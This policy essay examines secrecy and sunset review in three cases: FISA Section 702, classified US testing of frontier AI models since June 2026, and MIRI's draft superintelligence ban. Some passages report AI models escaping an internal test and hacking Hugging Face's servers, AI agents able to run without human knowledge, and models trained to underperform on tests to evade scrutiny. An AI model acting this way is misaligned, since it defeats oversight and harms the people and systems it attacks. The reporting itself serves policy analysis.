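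The section then lapsed. Techdirt blamed Trump's voting bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support had collapsed when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Sen. Ron Wyden blamed Cotton for blocking a five-week extension that included measures to increase transparency, in a statement from his office, *Wyden on Delay of Clayton Nomination Hearing* (2026). All three may have contributed, and none involves a finding that the program had stopped being useful.

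The surveillance did not stop, because a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, without a new law, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

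The clause prevents a sudden loss of intelligence, and it may have made legislators more willing to let the section lapse. Because of the clause, the lapse has so far provided no evidence about whether the country needs the program. Six days before the expiry, Cotton and Senator Chuck Grassley asked the administration to identify which targets it might lose and what other methods could cover them. These are good questions for a sunset review, but the senators asked them after two extensions and several failed attempts at a longer renewal.

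Sen. Ron Wyden's office says the law requires the government to release such opinions within 180 days. That period ended on September 13. The deadline did not seem impractical, because the government had published the previous year's opinion on September 12, 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI 2025). Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, had promised in July to meet the deadline, according to VPNLab.io's summary of a WIRED report, *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026). In October, *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque 2026) accused the administration of breaking the law to hide misconduct. The privacy group EPIC sued for the opinion on November 24.

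Supporters of the program want to renew it before the newly elected Congress meets in January. According to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Republican Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that waiting would produce "a very different 702".

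The expiry date gave one senator enough bargaining power to obtain a letter, but the letter did not make the administration publish anything. A stricter clause could bar any extension, however short, until the government has published the court's latest opinion and an independent reviewer's conclusion. Officials who wanted to keep the power would then have a reason to release the documents on time. But a future Congress could repeal that condition in the same bill that extended the power.

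### How the reviewers compare

| Reviewer | Full access | Independence | May ask about need | May publish a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US privacy board, 2013–14 | Mostly; agencies supplied the cases | Yes, in practice | Yes, for counterterrorism | Yes, after the leak |
| US privacy board since January 2025 | In law, much as before | No; the president fired three members | Yes | Staff reports only |
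| UK Bulk Powers Review | Yes | Partly; the government chose the reviewer | Partly; usefulness and alternatives, but not proportionality | Yes |
| Australia's monitor | Yes, with power to compel evidence | Mostly; the government once tried to abolish the office | Yes | Yes, in an unclassified version |
| US intelligence committees | Mostly | Partly; some members champion the agencies | Yes | Rarely |
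| US surveillance court | Partly; it relies on the agencies' accounts | Yes | No | Only after the executive declassifies its opinion |
| Ordinary US courts | Often none | Yes | No | Yes, but often without having seen the evidence |

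## Secret government testing of AI models in the United States since June 2026

In June 2026, the US government set up testing of AI models in which officials use secret criteria to decide which models need scrutiny and who may use them first. The testing is officially voluntary and is not a ban, since no federal law forbids a company to release a powerful model, but it shows how secret criteria work in practice. It began without any outside reviewer.

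### What the order contains

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to do two things.

Agencies had to develop "a classified benchmarking process", meaning secret standard tests of how well AI models perform cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. They also had to set a threshold of ability above which a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, counts as a "covered frontier model". The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

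The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold, judging a particular model against it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, which would make the director responsible for writing and applying the standard.

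The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for AI companies. The framework lets a company ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to make critical infrastructure more secure. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, according to legal commentary on Mondaq.

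Trump did not give the program an expiry date or require anyone to review it. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that he also did not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give Congress's audit office a role. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot sue under the order.

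### How voluntary the testing is

The order's testing provisions explicitly do not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But the government used another of its powers ten days later, on June 12, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, sent a directive to the AI company Anthropic. Within 90 minutes, the public worldwide had lost access to two of the company's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a nonprofit group filed in a later lawsuit. Mythos 5 returned at first only for trusted partners, whom the government did not name. The bureau lifted all its controls on both models on June 30.

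Protect Democracy alleges that the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model. These are one side's claims, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also states that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access.

Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, called this the first such request to an American company before a release. OpenAI agreed, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), and released the model more widely on July 9. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Google also gave the government one of its cybersecurity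 models before release.

A company can still lawfully refuse to take part, but it now knows that the government can force a model offline in an afternoon, and ignoring that would be reckless. The commentary on Mondaq suggests that participation may be nearly mandatory in practice because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. Breaking Defense (2026) argued that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking at all.

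### The halt to public test reports

Before June, the public could learn something about government tests from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that tested models under voluntary agreements with AI companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. But the center published some assessments, including research on security weaknesses in Chinese models, according to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office.

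On June 9, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that the White House was reining in the center. Officials had told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, and the order does not call for such a pause.

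Members of both parties responded to the report. On June 30 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish again where possible. In August Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify the block on reports. Khanna (2026) also asked why the White House had removed two of the center's leaders and why the center had taken down documents about its testing agreements.

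The pause seems to have continued. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. PBS News' version of the story, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), said that center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

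### The unpublished framework and the lawsuit

On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework was complete but would not describe it. The order classifies the tests but not the framework, and the official did not claim otherwise. The official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the names of the companies taking part, and the legal authority for the program. It did not ask for the classified tests or the threshold. It sued the agencies on September 1.

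The first release, of 132 pages, came two weeks later. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that censors had grayed out nearly everything of interest, though he gave no count of the withheld pages. About all he could learn was that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

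The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes the index of 30 records that came with the government's October 30 letter. The government withheld all 60 pages.

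| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (protected by another statute), 5 (internal advice and legal privilege) |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages, nearly all emails to AI companies, naming trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential business information) |

Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, but the official's remark in August implied that the framework was not classified. Either the remark was misleading, someone classified the framework later, or the government is claiming more than the exemption allows. The letter's phrase "grave damage to national security" falls between the "serious" and "exceptionally grave" damage in Obama's order, so the level of secrecy the government has in mind is unclear. A judge could examine these questions, but Bot Mutiny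 found no ruling on the exemptions as of early November.

In the disclosure model, reviewers have reason to go easier on a silent agency if the law may have barred it from speaking. In August, officials seemed free to publish the framework and chose not to, which should have made outsiders suspicious. In October, the government claimed that the framework was classified, which gave it an innocent explanation for its silence that it had lacked in August.

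The index also shows that outsiders can find out little about the program's legal basis. The government identified the draft order as the record covering legal authority but withheld all of it as internal advice and privileged communications.

In July the White House announced a related program, GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which AI companies and other businesses share information about software flaws. It depends on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025. When Protect Democracy sued for records, the protections were due to expire again on September 30, and the Senate had voted to extend them to December 11. A senior official said that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged", and Protect Democracy used the deadline to argue that Congress needed the records quickly. The deadline gives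 Congress a reason to ask about the clearinghouse, but not about the testing of models.

### What unnamed sources have described

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended White House meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed model (one that others cannot download) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and officials from several parts of the administration participate.

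The framework does not cover open models, which anyone can download and run. This is a large gap if the aim is to keep hacking tools from criminals. In August the administration was considering extending the framework to these models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

Companies commented on a draft, but at the meeting in early August they could not scan or photograph the final text, so even the companies subject to the rules had no copy of them. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that they were essentially relying on memory. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Accounts from memory may be wrong in detail.

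The most serious claims appeared on December 6 in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA "occasionally slows" unreleased models and examines them more thoroughly than the public knew. He also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but he did not identify his sources or the models, or give reasons for the decisions. If he is right, officials are making decisions much like the approvals that the order disclaims, unless the companies agreed each time to hold a model back.

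VandeHei also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that the administration asked them to pause this work. It is unclear whether all of them did. OpenAI and Anthropic have said in a joint statement that their researchers independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and the NSA has published a warning and guidelines. The request to pause has not been publicly confirmed. It would also go beyond the order, which covers the testing and release of models but not what companies may research.

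### The reasons for secrecy

The best reason for secrecy applies to the tests themselves. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that classifying them stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. A company that had seen the tests could also train a model to do badly on them to avoid scrutiny. These are the usual arguments for hiding what an inspector cannot detect, and they are convincing.

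The arguments for secrecy are weaker for the threshold that determines which models are covered. Because the program is voluntary, a company that wants to avoid review officially doesn't have to ask for one, so it has no need to design a model to fall just below a published threshold. Honest companies want to know early whether a model they are building is likely to be covered. Publishing a precise threshold might reveal something about the tests, but the government could instead describe in general terms what a covered model can do.

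The Daily Signal reports that defenders of the framework's secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the document is still changing. The second reason is weak, because agencies routinely publish rules and amend them later. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, thought there might be good reasons to classify the tests but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

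The government withholds the names of trusted partners because they come from confidential customer lists. Publishing the names might also show hackers which companies have early access to a powerful model. But without names or selection criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are favoring their friends, and the government could publish the criteria without identifying any customers.

The encryption story is the best evidence that temporary secrecy can be sensible. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei, who thought the government had handled the matter well. The discovery stayed secret for months before the NSA told businesses how to protect themselves. This resembles the physicists' decision in 1940 to withhold their graphite measurement. The example supports hiding a dangerous discovery for a while, but not hiding the number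 of models that officials have rejected.

### Proposed repairs

The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, proposed two changes in October 2026. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on money from AI companies. Government officials would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, would also publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

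The second change would take little time or money and would address much of the worry about favoritism. The first would take some of both, but it would help to catch technical errors, such as a test that rates a dangerous model as harmless. It does less well on the four tests of an outside reviewer. The assessors would probably have good access, but they already work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of the companies but much less independent of the agency whose judgment they were checking. They would also assess only the testing itself, not whether the country still needs it.

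In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

Congress could also replace the program with a law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the publication Transformer, Congress had three proposals before it in early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

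A refusal under the MONITOR Act would at least be based on a public law, unlike the rejections that VandeHei describes. But moving the work to the Commerce Department would not by itself make it open, since CAISI belongs to that department and has stopped publishing. The most useful clauses for a future sunset review would require the regulator to publish summaries of its results, report the rest to Congress and seek renewal on a fixed date.

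### What an outsider can judge today

Of the four questions in a sunset review, an outsider can best answer whether the danger persists, mostly because AI companies have published evidence of it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident on August 26. According to Protect Democracy, two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day and found that some 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack. People without a security clearance can conclude from this evidence that AI models can be dangerous hackers.

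It is almost impossible for outsiders to judge whether the testing reduces the danger, because there are no public figures on how many models the NSA has examined, how many it found dangerous or how often its tests miss a dangerous ability. The Hugging Face attack suggests that the reviews may come too late to prevent a similar escape. The attack happened inside OpenAI during testing, while officials have reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that are as close as possible to release.

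Some of the disruption from testing is public. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for up to 18 days in June, and most of OpenAI's customers waited about two weeks for GPT-5.6. The public cannot see how long the NSA has delayed other models. The government's own spending is also unclear because the order relies on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse.

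The obvious alternative to NSA testing is the work done until June by CAISI, a civilian unit that tested models and published some of its findings. The NSA may well be better at it. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models properly. Outsiders can't check this because the NSA's results are secret, so they can't tell what its tests find that CAISI's would have missed.

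## What a ban on superintelligence would keep secret, and who could then question it

The president could end the NSA's testing program by revoking a single order. An international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, would be much harder to end. No country has agreed to such a ban, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has drafted an agreement detailed enough to show what one would keep secret.

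MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. A conference published the main text without the articles in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call many of their numbers guesses and expect governments to negotiate the wording, so a real treaty might fill some of the gaps in their draft.

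### The limits and who would run them

The draft limits how much computation developers may use to train an AI model, measured in arithmetic steps. Anyone could train a model using fewer than 10²² steps without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal, and further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10²³. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² steps and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

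A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate chip tracking, test models and decide which research to restrict. It would answer to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council would act only by consensus and could recall the technical body's director-general. Either member could veto the technical body's decisions. American and Chinese intelligence services would do much of the checking. Every member country would also need a domestic agency to police its researchers.

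### What the articles would keep secret

Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the ban harder to verify, such as much more efficient training methods and better AI chips. The technical body would classify this research as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue under monitoring, but nobody could do, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds that officials might review papers on controlled research before publication.

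Scher and colleagues cite the born-secret rule of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. Under that law, scientists with clearances kept designing bombs, so the government always had people who understood the latest work. But under the draft, governments could not do prohibited research even in secret, so if the ban succeeded, a reviewer with a clearance would have no new prohibited research to read.

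Article IX covers how officials would check that researchers obey. They could interview people who used to work on restricted subjects, track where those people now work, and place auditors inside some organizations. The Council would receive reports on the findings that keep "as much sensitive information confidential as possible". The commentary suggests borrowing rules from intelligence-sharing agreements, including originator control, and notes in passing that this can shut out "potentially even oversight bodies". In 2014, for example, Europol refused to show the European Ombudsman a report without American consent.

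Under Article X, inspectors who visit a suspected site would give the Council only information relevant to the agreement. The technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it received or produced, unfiltered. Other member countries would have no such right, although the Council could invite some of them to its discussions and show them sensitive information. Brazil, for example, might have to prosecute its own researchers based on evidence its government had never seen.

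Article XIII lets the technical body test new models to find out whether the limits need changing. It may give member governments a summary, but MIRI's *Summary* describes the details as "secret by default". The director-general may release them to governments or the public if this "may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from advanced AI".

That exception would clearly cover a test showing that small models have become dangerous, but not one showing that they are harmless and that the limit could safely rise, because publishing the reassuring result does nothing to prevent extinction. A director-general who followed the rule honestly would therefore publish the alarming results and keep the reassuring ones secret. The same selection could help an agency protect itself from closure, but here it would happen even if nobody had a selfish motive. The drafters could fix this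 by also allowing the release of details that bear on whether the limits are still necessary.

### How the ban could change or end

The Council would convene a conference of all member countries every three years to check that the agreement's purposes and provisions "are being realized", which is mainly a question about whether the ban works. A delegate could still ask whether the ban is needed, because the preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", and those conditions can change. But the conference could not act on the answer, because only the Council can adopt amendments, by consensus, and it may ignore any that member countries recommend. The agreement has unlimited duration.

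Scher and colleagues regard the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the ban. Their worry is reasonable, because few enforcing agencies have opponents as rich as the AI companies would be, and the ban might well end too early. However, the same rule would let one government keep the ban in force after every other member had concluded it was pointless.

The draft sets no expiry date for the ban itself, but emergency changes to its rules would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them. In an emergency, the director-general could immediately change the training limits or the boundaries of restricted research.

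A country that thought the danger had passed could not easily prove it by leaving the agreement. It would have to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large groups of AI chips, and other countries could still attack its facilities if it seemed to be working toward superintelligence. The United States or China could probably leave anyway, and the agreement would then collapse. Scher and colleagues mention the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which also had unlimited duration. The United States withdrew from it in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. A ban on superintelligence could end in a similar dispute, without anyone having determined that ending it was safe.

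*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is an earlier version of the same plan that gives ordinary members much more power than the later one does. All members would meet at least once a year, with one vote each, to set policy and the budget. A council of 15, ten of them elected, would make most decisions by majority. If a declared training run broke the treaty, the agency would have to give every member enough information to judge the case. But the ban on publishing and most of the confidentiality rules are the same in both versions. Under the earlier version, more governments could question the ban, but they would have only slightly more evidence to use, and a majority could weaken the ban too soon.

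Scher and colleagues note in the conference version that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until the public strongly supported building superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that developers would do it safely and keep it under control. The fifteen articles include no such condition for ending a ban. Secrecy would make the condition difficult to meet, since scientists cannot reach a consensus on evidence they haven't seen.

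The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the draft's main models, came closer to having a sunset clause. It took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A superintelligence ban could also start with a fixed term, but a cheating government would then know when to have its secret project ready.

### Who could show that the danger had passed

Scher and colleagues do suggest when the ban might end. Their conditions include:

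- a record, over years, of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend
- a consensus among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a cautious development project under global monitoring

These conditions appear only in the main text. The articles do not require the Council to adopt them, report on progress toward them, or lift the ban once the world has met them.

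The Council would have the most information and the only power to act, but its members might decide for reasons other than the evidence. An American president, for example, might want to keep the ban because it holds China back, or drop it because American companies are ahead. The technical body would have the test results, but its staff would owe their jobs to the ban and most would probably believe in it. AI companies understand the technology better than anyone but could earn enormous sums if the ban ended, so legislators would be wise to discount what they said. Smaller countries might be more neutral, but they would have no right to the evidence and would depend on the Council's goodwill for access to chips.

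University scientists look like the best candidates. They would face three difficulties that reviewers of other bans mostly escape.

### When the decisive experiment is illegal

Chemists know what nerve gas does to people, so nobody has to make more of it to decide whether the ban on chemical weapons is still worthwhile. But nobody knows what a superintelligence would do, and a ban on superintelligence could prohibit the research that might help us find out.

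The draft does not list alignment research as a restricted subject, and the technical body could exempt safety evaluations from the training limits. But a training method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable, and officials would have to decide whether to allow it. Training runs above 10²² steps could use only methods on an approved list. A researcher with a new idea for safer training would need permission to try it at that scale, and inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method as a sign of illegal research.

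There is a more serious problem with the record of success that Scher and colleagues want to see. By their own argument for the ban, it would come from models too weak to show whether an alignment method works on superintelligence. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable models, when humanity could no longer recover from a failure. The ban is meant to prevent anyone from training such a model to test the method.

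Someone who expects problems to appear in milder forms first would find the same record much more convincing. Two honest reviewers could therefore read every secret file and still disagree about whether to end the ban. Publishing the files would let others see why the reviewers disagreed, but it would not resolve the disagreement.

### When the experts are out of practice

Few people can build the most advanced models. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. They also quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computing power. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

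After 15 years, the people with recent experience would mostly be violators, agency staff, and researchers working under exemptions from the agency. None of them would be an obvious choice as an independent reviewer. The ban on teaching would make it hard to train younger experts. Retired experts could still speak, but the authorities would be interviewing them and tracking their jobs, which might discourage them from criticizing the agency. A critic might also have no legal way to explain her objection. If she thinks the limits are too strict because some prohibited method is safe, she would have to describe the method to make her case.

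AI may make this loss less serious. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A model from before the ban would still contain its knowledge, so reviewers could consult it after the human experts had retired. But they would then be relying on an AI for advice about whether AI is safe, and they might not be allowed to ask, since Scher proposes monitoring what people use AI models for in order to catch prohibited research.

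### When the limits go out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴, the legal limit, after about four years. According to a MIRI blog post from December 2025, the improvement might be 60-fold a year when developers are catching up with abilities that some model already has.

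The ban on research is supposed to slow this down. As a rough model, suppose that the computation needed would fall by a factor of g each year without a ban, and that progress slows in proportion to the share s of research effort that continues. The time until the same ability takes a hundredth of the computation is then

ln 100 ÷ (s × ln g) years.

| Yearly improvement before the ban | All research continues | 10% continues | 1% continues |
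|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 years | 42 years | 420 years |
| 60-fold | 1 year | 11 years | 110 years |

The true relationship is probably messier, because a few talented people, or a few thousand copies of an AI model, might make most of the important discoveries. But given this range, no one could conclude much from the limits alone. They might be almost useless within a year or two, or stay effective after the governments that agreed to them are gone. A reviewer could tell which by looking at how capable the models trained just under the limit had become. The technical body would collect this evidence, but Article XIII makes it secret by default.

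### The case for the draft's secrecy

The argument for hiding methods is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. Someone who reads how to build a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium. Scher cites a finding that developers used the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models. The draft lets anyone own twice that much without monitoring, so a reader could test a published idea with little risk of discovery. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that a single idea, the transformer design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. An idea like that could not be withdrawn once published, and publishing it during a ban could undo about two years of restraint.

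This justifies withholding the methods, but not the rest of the evidence. Scher and colleagues reply that the IAEA also has strict confidentiality rules and still publishes regular, detailed reports. The technical body could do the same. But unlike the technical body, the IAEA can release the details of a report without first deciding that doing so might prevent human extinction, and its reports still don't give a detection rate for hidden weapons programs.

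Military action would be more open. Under Article XII, a country that attacks a suspected superintelligence project must publicly state its purpose, its targets and what would make it stop. It may delay this statement for security reasons, and it doesn't have to publish its evidence. The American public paper on Iraq in 2002 also gave reasons but left out the doubts. The Council would review every attack afterward, but because it acts by consensus, the United States and China could apparently each block a finding against itself.

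The draft also bars member countries from punishing whistleblowers and requires them to offer whistleblowers asylum. But it defines whistleblowers as people who report violations of the agreement or other activities that pose a serious risk of extinction. An employee of the technical body who reported a colleague for revealing an informant's name would qualify, because revealing the name violates the agreement. An analyst who reported that the director-general had withheld a reassuring study probably would not, because withholding it breaks no article and poses no serious risk of extinction. The protection covers only reports to the coalition or a member government, so it would not help anyone who went to a newspaper.

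Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers and cites as a model the US securities regulator, which pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Such a scheme would pay people for evidence that the ban is necessary but not for evidence that it isn't. Misconduct by the technical body could easily be added to the list of protected subjects, but a fair reward for reporting it would be harder to design.

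Scher and his colleagues would probably give the most weight to the possibility that ending the ban too early could be irreversible. Suppose a reviewer thinks that ending the ban while the danger persists would be 1,000 times as bad as keeping it for ten unnecessary years. She should vote to end it only if she puts the chance that the danger persists below about 0.1%. Suppose she starts at 10%, and each independent piece of evidence she finds is ten times as likely to turn up if the danger has passed. The first piece lowers her estimate to about 1%, the second to just over 0.1%, and the third to about 0.01%, so she needs three pieces before she should vote to end the ban.

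Three reports by the same agency, based on the same tests, would be little stronger as evidence than one. High stakes justify a very high standard of proof, but they also make evidence from outside the agency more valuable.

Keeping the ban also carries some risk. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of ending it against the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence anyway. Nobody can estimate the second risk without some idea of how many covert projects the inspectors would miss. A less drastic choice than ending the ban would be to raise the training limit tenfold, keep the inspections and see what happened. The technical body could do this if the Council agreed.

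### A disclosure list for a national agency

Suppose a country joins the ban and sets up the domestic agency that Article IX requires. Its legislature must vote every six years on whether to renew the agency, and appoints a few cleared reviewers whom the agency cannot dismiss. They could divide the agency's information like this:

| Information | Who sees it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The limits and the list of permitted methods | Everyone | Developers can plan work that stops just short of the limits |
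| How many training runs the agency approved, refused or stopped | Everyone | Refusals may hint at what a company was trying to build |
| The share of chips at military and other sites with lighter inspection | Everyone | A large share suggests a good place to hide a project |
| A range for the detection rate | Everyone | A low range may encourage violators and alarm other countries |
| How fast the computation needed for a given ability is falling | Everyone | A sudden fall reveals that someone has made a discovery |
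| The date and conclusion of every threat assessment, with any dissent | Everyone | Politicians may seize on a reassuring sentence |
| Full threat assessments and test results | Cleared reviewers | Legislators still have to take someone's word |
| Blind spots in the monitoring of chips | Cleared reviewers | A leak would show violators how to escape |
| Safety research that the agency refused to allow | Cleared reviewers | Other scientists cannot judge whether the refusals were sensible |
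| Intelligence from allies | Cleared reviewers | Allies may share less |
| Names of informants | Nobody outside the agency | The agency could exaggerate what its sources know |
| The next inspection site | Nobody outside the agency until afterward | A corrupt official could warn the site |
| Working code for prohibited methods | Nobody outside the agency | Reviewers cannot confirm that the methods work |

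The objection to publishing the rate of progress is serious. The silence of American scientists alerted the Soviet physicist Flyorov in 1942, and a sudden drop in an official statistic would be a much clearer signal. The agency could instead publish a three-year average, which would hide when a discovery was made but still show whether the limits were going out of date.

Allies will probably object to reviewers seeing their secrets. Each sharing agreement should therefore state, before any sharing starts, that the reviewers count as part of the agency. If an ally refuses, the agency would have to tell the reviewers how much of its threat assessment depended on material they couldn't see.

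AI companies have already accepted something close to the middle level of access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with nonpublic information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes its published conclusion that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. Readers learned this without getting access to the models. But the companies had agreed to the review, and an agency whose survival was at stake might not agree to one, so the law would have to give reviewers a right of access.

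Withholding the code for prohibited methods is the hardest choice to defend, because the whole case for renewal might depend on a method that only the agency has seen. The reviewers could choose a test, watch the agency's staff run it on a monitored computer, and take away only the score. They would learn whether the method worked without learning how. But they would have to know which test to choose, and by the third or fourth renewal vote it might be difficult to find anyone outside the agency with that knowledge.
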